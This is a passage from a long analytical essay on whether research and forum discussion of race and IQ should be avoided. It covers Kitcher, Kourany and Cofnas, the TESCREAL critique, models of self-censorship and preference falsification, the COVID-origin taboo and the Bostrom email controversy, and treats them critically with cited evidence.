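| Average change | | 0 | +4.4 points |

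A fair-minded public can't expect research to move its beliefs in a particular direction, because if it did, it should already have changed its mind. A prejudiced public moves towards the claim on average, even when the research is equally likely to count for or against it. As *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement* notes, this is why Kitcher's conclusion covers research that promises to debunk racist views. The political asymmetry could make research harmful even with a fair-minded public, if a 12-point rise in belief does more damage than a 12-point fall undoes.

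According to Mercer in *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, Kitcher also wanted universities to actively discourage this research. He did not call for an official ban because he thought the ban's opponents would present themselves as "the gallant heirs of Galileo" (quoted in Prindle Institute, 2019). But informal pressure can also lead people to present themselves this way. One person in the Parr dispute believed that a fairly large minority of effective altruists already regarded the hereditarian hypothesis as forbidden knowledge, though no government had banned it.

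Critics have also questioned how far Kitcher's argument extends. His reasoning would count against research on almost anything if open debate did not work in most of science. He claims that open debate fails only in some areas, such as the study of race and sex, and *Science, Biases, and the Threat of Global Pessimism* examines that claim. Alberto Cordero, in *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry*, finds some of the key premises unconvincing.

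Another reply draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who thinks scientists can overcome bias by freely criticising one another's background assumptions. On this view, a biased field needs more debate and more varied critics. That may work in a large discipline with Black geneticists and psychologists in senior posts, but it is much less likely to work on a forum where few members are Black and many of those few would rather leave than take part.

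Janet Kourany argued for restrictions in *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2016). Scientists have claimed for centuries that women are less intelligent than men and Black people less intelligent than White people, and other scientists have corrected them for just as long. Kourany concludes that correction isn't enough, because the claims keep coming back and hurt people each time. Freedom of research is extremely important, but it already has limits. For example, scientists can't experiment on people without their consent, however much they might learn.

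Kourany's critics objected that her evidence of harm relied on one study of stereotype threat, the theory that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. Women in the study did worse on a mathematics test. The theory has since become much more doubtful. Wicherts, who had exposed the problems with Lynn's data, helped run a study of more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students that found no such effect on girls' mathematics scores. This weakens Kourany's case, but exclusion, discrimination and violence could do harm without affecting test scores.

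One of these critics, Gerhard Meisenberg, argues in *Should Cognitive Differences Research Be Forbidden?* (2019) that knowledge of group differences is not always more harmful than the false beliefs people might hold instead, and that societies should work on values that let them use such knowledge well. He and Lynn also co-wrote a 2010 paper that, according to Replication Index's *ChatGPT Recommends Retraction of Racist Article in the Journal “Intelligence”* (2025), defended national IQs on the grounds that they correlate with skin colour. That is a reason to distrust data he has compiled, but not his philosophical argument, since readers can check each step for themselves.

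Kitcher's political asymmetry does not hold for every group and every false belief. People who wrongly believe that a successful minority got ahead by cheating can become violent, as the history of antisemitism shows. Parr similarly argued that explanations based on mistreatment are more dangerous than genetic ones. The asymmetry is much more plausible for Black Americans, who have far more to fear from a revival of old beliefs that they are inferior than White Americans have from an exaggerated account of discrimination.

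Nathan Cofnas replies that avoiding the subject would leave people unprepared for an answer that is coming anyway. In *Research on group differences in intelligence* (2020), he predicted that scientists would very soon identify many of the genetic variants behind individual differences in intelligence, and said society should be prepared to find that they are unevenly distributed between populations. Researchers have since found many variants associated with education, but polygenic scores still can't provide a fair comparison between populations. People can also prepare by agreeing that nobody's rights depend on a group average, which requires no research on race.

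James Flynn, who rejected the hereditarian hypothesis, complained that universities would fund the most mundane projects but never a proper test of genetic differences between races. He said he could only assume that academics feared what they would find. Kitcher's argument suggests a better reason for refusing to fund such a test, since someone can expect a reassuring result and still expect the public to misuse it. Flynn's discovery of rising IQ scores shows that research on race does not always do harm. A forum discussion, however, produces no new data, so it carries many of the risks of that research with little chance of a discovery like Flynn's.

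### From eugenics to artificial general intelligence

Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the measurement of intelligence, and Sear explains that he wanted to rank people on a trait he considered desirable. American states later sterilised about 60,000 people under eugenic programmes. Officials had labelled many of them "feeble-minded". Hitler admired *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916), by the American eugenicist Madison Grant, and Nazi defendants offered the book as evidence at Nuremberg.

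Many sterilisation programmes targeted poor and disabled people of every race, so this history is a warning about heredity and state power in general, not only about racial claims. Stalin's regime made the opposite error. It suppressed genetics and imprisoned the plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in custody in 1943. Neither history shows what causes the IQ gap, but both are good reasons to be wary of letting officials enforce a theory of heredity.

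Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work, has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements that they argue overlap in people and ideas.

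Many of the links are real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society a few years later. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, after years on the Extropians' mailing list. His 2002 paper on existential risks included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, lowering humanity's abilities, though he thought this would happen far too slowly to matter.

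Gebru and Torres infer that AGI's promoters have inherited the eugenicists' habit of ranking minds and their dream of a superior kind of being. They think this leads companies to build systems that have no defined purpose, that nobody can test properly, and that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They would prefer engineers to build systems for specific tasks.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to the critique in 2023, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They pointed to a long tradition of left-wing transhumanism and objected to treating different movements as one ideology. Ozy Brennan made a similar objection in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, belongs to several of the movements in the bundle and wants to stop companies from building the systems that others in it are racing to build.

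The larger difficulty is showing that eugenic origins cause errors today. Galton also developed correlation and regression, and Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, helped create modern statistics. Geneticists now use their methods to criticise racial theories. An unpleasant origin is useful evidence against later work when someone can identify what was passed down and show that it still causes mistakes. Lynn's data are a clear case. The idea that intelligence lies on a single scale may be another, since AI researchers who assume that a machine's abilities rise together can misjudge what it will do. But the danger from an AI system that can break into computer networks does not depend on Galton's views about intelligence.

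The critics' complaint about systems with no defined purpose is also serious, and it doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can investigate whether a general-purpose model is harder to test than a narrow one. Embryo selection has a closer link to eugenics. Its advocates would leave the choice to parents, which is very different from forced sterilisation. Critics can still ask how free that choice would be if most other parents were selecting for intelligence, and what the practice would imply about disabled people.

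### The claim, the manner and the person

In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned what Bostrom had written in an email, but readers had to work out whether it objected to his claim, his wording or his character. Each objection needs different evidence. If his sentence was about average test scores, it described a real gap, but calling people "stupid" goes well beyond any test result. The slur and his evident pleasure in the offensive wording were wrong even if he was right about the scores. Judging his character would require looking at how he has treated people since and at his two apologies, the first of which he sent within a day of the email.

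The philosopher Hicks argues that the trouble with Nazi race scientists is that they are Nazis, and that odious moral views are enough reason to marginalise someone. This argument applies to Lynn, who wanted whole populations to disappear, but not to a researcher who hesitantly finds the hereditarian hypothesis plausible and treats everyone decently. Even the participant in the Parr dispute who was appalled by the hereditarians thought only a tiny fraction of the effective altruists who believed the hypothesis were white nationalists.

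The dispute over Cofnas's position at Ghent University shows how easily different objections get mixed together. Ghent hired him in March 2026, and more than 2,000 people signed a petition against the appointment. In August the university opened a preliminary disciplinary investigation after he made public remarks about Jason Arday, a British professor who had died by suicide and whom Cofnas had earlier accused of plagiarism. The *Open letter on the suspension of Nathan Cofnas at Ghent University*, written by colleagues who supported the investigation, quoted his prediction that Black people would vanish from almost all high-profile jobs outside sport and entertainment under a meritocracy. It also quoted his view that legislators should consider how policies affect the racial makeup of society. The prediction is an empirical claim, but the advice to legislators is a political proposal, which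 people can condemn without settling any question about genetics.

The letter denied that the investigation infringed academic freedom, but *Cofnas to remain at Ghent after intervention by US ambassador* (Attenborough, 2026) reports that the Committee for Academic Freedom remained concerned about it. *Ghent University extends disciplinary measures against philosopher* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Ghent extended its restrictions on Cofnas by three months in November. He has to work from home, may not teach, and may research only the subjects he was hired to study. An investigation into remarks about a colleague has thus limited which questions he can work on. This makes it harder for Ghent to show that it is judging his conduct and not his opinions.

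## Whether silence on one subject distorts thinking about others

Most people in AI safety could easily accept knowing less about race and IQ, but Zack M. Davis, who writes on LessWrong about the philosophy of language and self-censorship, thinks avoiding the subject does much wider damage. In the argument over the 2021 review of *The Bell Curve*, Davis said that distortions on one topic can spread to neighbouring topics and to people's understanding of what reasoning looks like. In Davis's example, someone makes a concession that seems harmless, and five years later sincerely claims that dolphins are fish.

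steven0461, who wanted to keep such posts off the forum, replied that nobody was proposing to lie. If LessWrong openly declined to discuss the book, it would make no false claims about it and would have nothing to rationalise later. Members could get their opinions elsewhere, as they already do on many subjects. On this view, an avoided topic is like a blank area on a map, which leads nobody astray.

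Davis answered that an omission can mislead when the missing information is relevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky had given the example of a campaign manager who publishes a candidate's true answers to a questionnaire but leaves out the one that would look bad. Davis didn't think people had to include relevant information whatever the consequences, but wanted those who avoid subjects to protect the forum's image to admit that they were giving something up.

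steven0461 also thought a complete ban was easier to allow for than a partial one. If a forum seems to debate a subject frankly but punishes some of the answers, its members have a reason to talk themselves into an inoffensive opinion, so that they have something to be frank about.

### Lies and excuses

Davis cited two of Yudkowsky's essays from 2008. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, Yudkowsky imagines falsely telling a geologist that a pebble came from a particular beach. The geologist may notice that the pebble is the wrong kind of rock, or isn't worn enough, because facts are connected in ways a liar can't foresee. Covering up one false claim may therefore take several more. Someone who invents a business trip may have to invent a client, and then a reason not to phone the boss.

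This explains how lies spread but doesn't support Davis's view of silence. Yudkowsky ends by saying it is sometimes okay to shut up, and that silence carries less of this risk than lying.

The other essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, is more useful to Davis. In it, Yudkowsky argues that people who defend a false belief may end up attacking the rules of reasoning that would expose it. A creationist who can't explain the fossils may insist that everyone has a right to their own opinion, and a person who accepts that rule will reason worse about everything. People can keep quiet about a subject without adopting any such rule, but their excuses for keeping quiet sometimes depend on one. A moderator can say "this would lose us allies" without changing anyone's standards of evidence, but saying "only a bad person would ask" teaches people to judge questions by who asks them.

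Davis's remark about dolphins alluded to a real dispute. In 2014 Scott Alexander argued that people draw the boundaries of categories to suit their purposes, so it isn't an error to count whales as fish, and he applied the same reasoning to transgender people. Davis came to think that many rationalists had accepted a bad theory of language because it led to a comfortable conclusion about gender, and he spent years arguing against the theory. Yudkowsky's tweets in 2018 had seemed to Davis to support it, and Yudkowsky published a clarification in 2020.

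This is probably the best example from within the community of distortion spreading to other subjects, since a theory of categories matters to anyone who studies how minds form concepts. But people can believe that categories are tools for reasons unrelated to gender, and some philosophers held this view long before the dispute. The theory also spread because its supporters argued for it publicly. If they had said nothing about gender, there would have been no new theory to spread, so the case is a better warning against convenient arguments than against silence.

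### What a listener can learn from half the evidence

Davis had worked out the effect of omissions more carefully in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), using a biased coin. In a version with slightly different numbers, a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and you think heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone flips it ten times and gets five heads and five tails, but tells you only about the heads.

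Each head is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely if the coin favours heads. If you think the five heads are all the evidence, the odds that it favours heads are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If you know that there were ten flips and that the reporter never mentions tails, you can work out that the other five were tails. They cancel out the heads, and you stay at 50%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the coin had landed on heads only twice:

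| What the listener hears | Belief in a heads bias after 5 heads, 5 tails | Belief in a heads bias after 2 heads, 8 tails |
|---|---|---|
| All ten results | 50% | 8% |
| Only the heads, which the listener takes to be all the evidence | 88% | 69% |
| Only the heads, but the listener knows the rule and the number of flips | 50% | 8% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |

Selective reporting can make a trusting listener confident of the wrong answer, even if every report is true. Total silence leaves the listener ignorant but no more wrong than before. That ignorance is a real loss in the last column, where ten honest reports would have nearly settled the matter. The table also assumes that the reporter would have kept quiet however the coin landed. If people fall silent only when the results are unwelcome, listeners can infer something about the results from their silence.

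A listener who knows that the reporter hides tails also needs to know how many flips there were. If they think five and ten flips are equally likely, hearing about five heads should make them about 57% confident in a heads bias. Someone is in a similar position if they know that a community avoids a subject but not how much evidence it is leaving out.

steven0461's proposal corresponds to the bottom row, provided that the avoided subject has no bearing on anything the forum still discusses. Where it does have a bearing, a blank on one subject turns into selective reporting on another. Imagine a forum that discusses why a profession has few Black members but never mentions one of the possible explanations. If that explanation deserves 5% of the weight, a reader who thinks the list is complete will give each of the others about 5% too much. If it deserves half the weight, the reader will give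 each of the others twice what it deserves. The error therefore depends on how relevant and how plausible the missing explanation is.

Davis also modelled a softer taboo. In this model, people see each fact as helping the Blues, the Greens or neither. In a Green city, anyone who reports more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones starts to lose friends and promotions. Suppose nine facts bear on a decision, three of each kind. Each honest resident can safely mention only one Blue fact, but different residents mention different ones, so all three come up, though each only a third as often as the other facts.

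Davis scored the resulting decisions by entropy, a measure from information theory, based on how evenly the public discussion covers the nine facts. Full and equal coverage scores 3.17. The cautious truth-tellers, who follow the soft taboo, score 3.03, a loss of about 4%. A city of partisans who suppress every Blue fact scores 2.58, a loss of about 18%. Davis warned readers to be sceptical of the made-up assumptions. The choice of entropy as a measure of value also matters a lot, since one crucial Blue fact might be worth more than the other eight together.

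As a remedy, Davis suggested that people tell one another how they are filtering their evidence, because "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". This is close to what steven0461 wanted from a declared ban, though they disagreed about whether such a ban was worth having. On both accounts, a community that promises fearless truth-telling while quietly avoiding some truths is worse. It does the most harm to sincere newcomers because they believe the promise.

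### Thunder before lightning

Scott Alexander described a much more destructive process in *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017). The title refers to Andrey Kolmogorov, a Soviet mathematician who said whatever the authorities wanted about politics, did honest work in everything else, and used his status to protect other scientists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had recommended this strategy, and Alexander asked what harm it does.

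Alexander imagines that every government and university starts insisting that thunder comes before lightning. This seems harmless because nothing important depends on it. But the authorities can't admit that it is a polite fiction, so they say that they love the truth and have discovered that thunder comes first. Curious people believe them and write in to correct the mistake. A real example is Leonid Kantorovich, another Soviet mathematician, who wrote to Stalin's government to explain that it was running the economy badly, and survived.

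The damage then grows. The authorities punish the people who speak up, who tend to be the most observant and honest. They close the schools that produce such people, so teachers learn that rote repetition is safer than curiosity. If believers in global warming are more likely than others to be right about lightning, their opponents can use the heresy to discredit them. Careerists who will swear that thunder comes first get the senior jobs. Anyone trying to understand light has to calculate its speed one way during storms and another way the rest of the time.

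Alexander still thought Kolmogorov's strategy was better than nothing, provided its followers also built a "whisper network". They would tell promising students in private which beliefs are dangerous to state, reassure them that they aren't evil for doubting, and keep them from rejecting everything else they had learned. This is risky, because a student may inform on a teacher, or someone may hack a teacher's private email years later. The network also favours people who know the right insiders. Alexander thought it could sometimes be the only place to learn that a heresy is wrong.

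A commenter, hnau, objected that the lightning rule is a poor stand-in for real orthodoxies because anyone can see that it is false and it does nothing for the society that enforces it. Medieval theology and Stalinist communism were much harder to check, and they were useful to the people who upheld them. hnau added that a young truth-teller may not realise they are taking sides in a power struggle or damaging a useful institution.

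The objection matters for race and IQ, because nobody can establish the hereditarian hypothesis by simple observation, and most geneticists who have addressed it reject it. But a curious student can easily discover that average test scores differ between racial groups. A community that punished people for mentioning the scores would be like Alexander's authorities, while one that discussed them accurately without speculating about genes would not.

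Alexander's parable also depends on people having to assert something false. Moderators who publish a list of excluded topics can say openly that their forum is avoiding a subject, which the authorities in the parable can't do. His argument is therefore much stronger against organisations that require staff to profess a belief than against those that ask them not to discuss a subject at work.

Soviet biology is a test of how far such damage spreads. In a 1940 paper, Kolmogorov showed that plant-breeding data published as evidence against Mendel's laws of inheritance fitted them very well. Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support, replied in effect that mathematics had no authority over biology. To defend a false doctrine about heredity, its supporters thus had to reject statistics too, at least as applied to heredity, which is the kind of spread that Davis fears. Yet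 Soviet mathematics and physics remained among the best in the world. The harm was terrible in genetics and agriculture but much smaller in distant fields, even though the state enforced the doctrine with prison.

### Why loyal members stop talking

In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, the economist Glenn Loury (1994) explained how a community can silence people who share its values, even if nobody plans it. When someone makes a political argument, listeners want to know what kind of person would say it, because a speaker with hostile aims may be trying to manipulate them. Loury thinks this suspicion is a reasonable defence.

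Suspicion of people who make a taboo remark can sustain itself. People who care about a community's values usually also care about staying in good standing. If the community punishes the remark, they will avoid making it, even when they think it is true. The people still willing to make it will mostly be those who don't share the values, so listeners will have good reason to be suspicious.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 90% of a community's members share its values, and 60% of the others would make a certain offensive remark. If 5% of the members who share the values would also make it, a person who makes the remark has a 57% chance of not sharing them. Members who share the values notice this and become more careful. Once only 1% of them would make the remark, the chance rises to 87%. The remark has become much stronger evidence that a person doesn't share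 the community's values, even though nobody's values have changed.

Loury compares the result to Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People hoard valuable coins and spend poor ones. Similarly, moderates keep their opinions to themselves while extremists go on talking, so public debate looks more polarised than people really are. In AI safety, this would mean that unusually many of the people willing to raise race and IQ enjoy giving offence, which makes everyone else more reluctant to discuss the subject.

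One of Loury's examples shows how a taboo can make a related question hard to examine. In the 1980s, American activists wanted universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Whether sanctions would help or hurt Black South Africans was partly a technical question in economics. The moral consensus against apartheid was right, but because the apartheid government argued that sanctions would hurt Black South Africans, anyone who proposed studying the question seemed to be on the government's side. Activists did not take Helen Suzman seriously when she opposed sanctions, although she had fought apartheid for decades.

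Loury thinks that groups can pursue disastrous policies that many members privately doubted from the start. In a later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, he adds that apparent consensus can stop being evidence of anything when many people respond to the same pressures. But some self-censorship is worth having, since people who say every unkind thing they think make conversation harder for others. *Self censorship for democrats* calls self-censorship an "ordinary vice" that democracies should tolerate, partly because the alternatives would violate the same democratic values.

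The economist Timur Kuran studied people who go beyond self-censorship and publicly support something they privately oppose, which he called preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used this to explain why regimes that seem popular can collapse suddenly, as those in Eastern Europe did in 1989.

Ten colleagues might all privately doubt a policy but differ in how readily they say so. The first will object regardless, the second only after one person has, the third only after two, and so on. Once the first speaks, all ten end up objecting. But if the second were slightly more timid and waited for two others, only the first would ever object, and the policy would seem to have 90% support even though all ten still doubted it.

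Kuran also thought that public silence changes private beliefs over time. People who have a forbidden thought hide it, and their children may never hear the arguments for it and so never have the thought. Silence can distort thinking this way without anyone lying, and even in people who don't know that anything is missing. steven0461 could reply that a forum which announces the topics it excludes, and whose members can read about them elsewhere, is very different from a society where nobody discusses them.

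### The adviser who fears looking biased

In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris, also an economist, built a mathematical model of a problem like Loury's. The paper begins with a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If the scientist says so, a policymaker may suspect the scientist of racism and discount their advice on other subjects.

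The model has an adviser and a decision-maker, who meet twice. At each meeting:

1. The truth about some question is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. In the example, 1 means that affirmative action is a bad policy.
2. The adviser sees a signal that is right with probability γ, which is more than half but less than 1.
3. The adviser says "0" or "1". Saying either costs nothing, and nobody can check what the signal was.
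4. The decision-maker chooses an action *a*, which can be any number. The truth then comes out, and the decision-maker reconsiders whether the adviser is biased.

The decision-maker wants the action to match the truth. If ω is the truth, and the weights x₁ and x₂ measure how much each meeting matters, the decision-maker's payoff is:

−x₁(a₁ − ω₁)² − x₂(a₂ − ω₂)²

The decision-maker's best action equals the probability that the truth is 1. An unbiased adviser has the same payoff as the decision-maker. A biased adviser has a payoff of y₁a₁ + y₂a₂, so he always wants a higher action and would like the decision-maker to believe that the truth is 1.

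At the second meeting nobody has a future reputation to protect, so an unbiased adviser tells the truth and a biased one always says "1". The decision-maker knows this. If signals are right 75% of the time, hearing "1" raises the probability of 1 from 50% to 75% when the adviser is certainly unbiased, but only to 53% when the adviser has a 20% chance of being unbiased. An unbiased adviser therefore has a reason to want to be seen as unbiased, even without vanity or fear of punishment.

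At the first meeting, this reason works against honesty. Suppose half of all advisers are unbiased and truthful, and the others always say "1". The decision-maker will update as follows:

| What the adviser says | What turns out to be true | Chance that the adviser is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% |

Saying "1" damages the adviser's reputation even when 1 is correct. An unbiased adviser whose signal is 1 must therefore choose between giving good advice now and keeping influence later. With these numbers, lying becomes the better choice once the second decision matters about 12 times as much as the first.

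But if unbiased advisers say "0" whatever they see, the decision-maker learns little from hearing "0", and saying "1" hurts an adviser's reputation even more. Biased advisers then gain less from saying "1", so they too say "0" more often. Morris proves that when the later decision is important enough, the decision-maker learns nothing from the first meeting. The policymaker ignores even a scientist who sincerely supports affirmative action, because any scientist would claim to support it.

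The result depends on advisers' circumstances and motives. If advisers can prove what they saw, concern for their reputation encourages honesty. An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is also more likely to stay honest. Judging people by their advice can also lead biased advisers to moderate what they say and help the decision-maker identify them. Morris finds that the overall effect on the decision-maker may be good or bad.

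The model explains well how a community can lose information about a taboo subject, but it doesn't predict that the loss will spread to other subjects. The adviser misleads the decision-maker about the first question to be believed about the second, and then answers the second honestly. Because the decision-maker understands the adviser's incentives, the bad advice leaves them less informed but doesn't bias their decisions on average. The loss would spread only under further assumptions. For instance, advisers may not know which future questions will make them look biased, and start hedging on all of them. Or listeners may trust the advice completely, like the person who hears about five heads and becomes 88% confident.

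Reputation can also distort advice in the opposite direction. In a community that admires people for defying respectable opinion, an adviser may worry about looking timid and endorse a taboo claim too readily. If Morris's model explains why mainstream academics reject the hereditarian hypothesis, the model might also explain why some rationalists accept it.

### How many people keep quiet

There is good evidence that scholars censor themselves. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo. They then invited 4,603 psychology professors at leading American universities to take an anonymous survey about ten of those conclusions, and 470 answered. The professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each conclusion was true, and how reluctant they would be to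 share their beliefs about it in a professional setting such as a conference.

One claim was that genes explain at least 10% of racial differences in intelligence test scores. Professors' average confidence in it was 29, and their average reluctance to share their beliefs about it was 40. Responses varied widely on both measures, and some professors were certain the claim was true while others were certain it was false. Reluctance was highest, at about 50, for the claim that sexual coercion evolved because it gave some men an advantage.

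For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who were more confident that the claim was true were more reluctant to speak about it, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.50. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where professors who were more doubtful were more reluctant to speak, with a correlation of −0.56 between confidence and reluctance.

If people who believe a taboo claim speak less openly than those who don't, the consensus against it could look stronger than it is. Suppose 30 of 100 professors believe a claim and 70 don't. If half of the believers and 80% of the others speak openly, an observer will hear 15 people for the claim and 56 against, and will estimate support at 21% instead of 30%. The observer would still be right about which side is the majority. Self-censorship on this scale would not make a widely accepted claim about race and IQ look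 widely rejected.

Tenured and untenured professors had almost the same average self-censorship scores (40.0 and 40.6). Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because tenure doesn't protect people from what they fear most, such as attacks on social media (average fear 64) and ostracism by some of their peers (55). Fear of being fired averaged only 18. The professors strongly disliked colleagues who campaign on moral grounds to retract papers, so they may have feared a hostile minority more than the profession as a whole.

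Only about 10% of the professors who received an invitation took part. They resembled the wider group in age, sex, rank and politics, but professors who censor themselves at work might avoid a survey about self-censorship, or be especially keen to answer it. The correlations also can't show whether believing a taboo claim makes people quiet, or whether people who feel persecuted become more attached to it.

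Other surveys have found similar results. In 2024 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which campaigns for free speech, surveyed 6,269 academics at 55 American colleges and universities. 35% said they had toned down something they wrote to avoid controversy, compared with 9% in a survey of social scientists in the 1950s. Forest Romm and Kevin Waldman reported in 2025 that 88% of the 1,452 students they interviewed at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan said they had at some point pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. This is direct evidence of preference falsification, but the figure would include students who had pretended only once, and students at two universities may not be typical.

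### Does the silence spread?

None of these surveys tested whether avoiding one subject makes people think worse about others. The closest evidence in Clark and colleagues' work is that professors who kept quiet about one of the ten conclusions tended to keep quiet about the rest. The reliability score for their combined measure, 0.92, implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 between any two topics. This may be because silence about one taboo encourages silence about another, or because some people are cautious about everything. All ten topics were taboo, so the survey doesn't show whether the same professors speak less freely about other subjects, such as memory or eyesight.

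Better evidence comes from a controversy over sex research. In 2003 a conservative Christian group circulated a list of more than 150 scientists with federal grants to study subjects such as HIV and sexual behaviour. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and surveyed 82. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics from their research. Around a tenth said the controversy had made them more committed to the work.

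Here silence did spread, from the projects under attack to others that the scientists thought might be attacked next. These subjects carried a similar risk, as in Loury's example of sanctions. Kempner did not find that the scientists had become worse at statistics or less honest about safe subjects, though she wasn't testing for that.

Crude enforcement can extend a taboo to unrelated subjects. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz published a list of federal science grants that he said promoted left-wing ideology. ProPublica found that the list included a study of how mint plants evolve, apparently because its description used words like "diversify", and a device to stop severe bleeding, whose description mentioned "trauma". Researchers who see this have a reason to avoid harmless words as well as controversial ideas. Davis similarly argued that people who impose social punishment respond to a few words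 at a time and can't tell an honest observer from a partisan.

Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested something close to Kuran's idea that silence makes people stop wanting to know. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they ran an experiment with about 1,800 students in Beijing that provided free tools to get around the Chinese government's internet controls. Free access alone had almost no effect on how much the students read about politically sensitive subjects. But when Chen and Yang also encouraged some of them to read foreign news for a few months, those students kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge and opinions changed substantially.

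The students had underestimated the value of the information they were missing, which is evidence against the idea that people will seek out missing information on their own. Ngo's friend who asked whether a controversial topic mattered might be underestimating its value too. But these students had grown up under a powerful state that censored news about their own government. A LessWrong reader who can't discuss *The Bell Curve* on the forum can still find hundreds of articles about it in a minute.

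Nobody has done a comparable study in AI safety. One study could compare how well forecasters or researchers from communities with strict and loose topic rules answer questions unrelated to the forbidden topics. If Davis is right that bad habits of reasoning spread, people from the strict communities should do worse, even after allowing for differences in ability. Another study could ask AI safety researchers how freely they discuss a range of technical and strategic questions, and see whether their answers change after a scandal about something else.

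### The origin of COVID-19

The dispute over COVID-19's origin is a well-documented case of an early taboo on a serious scientific question. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised it, ran a non-profit that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the statement did not mention. In March, Kristian Andersen and four other scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Private messages, later made public, show that only weeks earlier Andersen had thought a laboratory escape quite likely. He says new evidence changed his mind.

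Donald Trump and other Republicans promoted the laboratory theory, and many people came to associate it with hostility to Asians. The biologist Alina Chan later said that scientists had been afraid of being linked to Trump and becoming a tool for racists. This is the inference Loury described, in which people judge a claim by who usually makes it. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said people had made the virus. That May, a letter from 18 scientists in *Science* called for a proper investigation of both natural and laboratory origins, and Facebook dropped its rule less than two weeks later.

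Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from. The CIA said in January 2025 that a research-related origin was more likely, but with low confidence. An expert group at the World Health Organization concluded that June that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, though it could not rule out a laboratory accident. When the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 experts for a 2024 report, they gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. A theory with a one-in-five chance of being true deserved discussion, but the taboo was not hiding an established fact.

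Open debate has not always helped the taboo side. In 2024 two men staked $100,000 each on a long public debate about the origin of COVID-19. Both judges decided that the virus had come from animals, and Scott Alexander covered the debate in detail. People who had heard only that the laboratory theory was taboo could now see detailed arguments against it.

The case shows that respected scientists can make an open question look settled for more than a year, and that political associations can be a large part of the reason. It also shows damage to discussion of a related subject, how laboratories should handle dangerous viruses. That question matters whatever started this pandemic, but people who raised it in 2020 risked sounding as if they endorsed the laboratory theory. There is much less sign that the silence affected more distant subjects. Scientists still disagreed loudly about masks, school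 closures and whether the virus spread through the air, and they developed vaccines in record time.

The taboo on discussing whether Covid came from a Wuhan laboratory mattered because virologists and safety regulators needed to answer that question. A closer parallel in AI safety would be a taboo on a subject within the field, such as an employer's unwillingness to let staff discuss how dangerous its models are. The cause of racial IQ gaps has much less to do with AI safety than the Wuhan laboratory had to do with virology, so silence about it can distort thinking about fewer related subjects.

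## What controversy has cost in reputation, money and recruits

The cautious camp predicts that discussing taboo subjects will drive away donors and recruits, and the opposing camp predicts that punishing such discussion will drive away independent thinkers. Three controversies since 2023 offer some evidence about both predictions. Few of the predicted effects have been easy to document, and some of the losses that people blame on these controversies began before them.

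### Nick Bostrom's email

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archives of the Extropians mailing list for embarrassing material, so he decided to publish the worst of it himself. His *Apology for an Old Email* reproduced and repudiated a message he had sent in 1996, during a discussion about offensive ways of communicating. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported the message's main claim, that Black people are more stupid than White people. The College Fix quotes Bostrom telling the list that it was laudable to get people used to offensive truths, but he warned those who did so to "be prepared that you may suffer some personal damage".

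In his apology, Bostrom withdrew the whole email and called the slur in it repulsive. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity, which he called a moral travesty. He left open whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, saying the question was outside his expertise and of no particular interest to him. He rejected eugenics as people usually understand the term, but favoured giving parents a wide choice in genetic screening.

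Bostrom also said that the email did not represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with what he said at the time, that he thought the sentence about Black people was true. One EA Forum commenter suggested that he had enjoyed the contrast between how repugnant the sentence sounded and its literal claim about averages, and had not endorsed what any normal reader would take it to mean. Others wanted him to explain why he had written it and what had changed. One critic thought the apology did more damage than the email, because Bostrom had presumably thought carefully about the apology.

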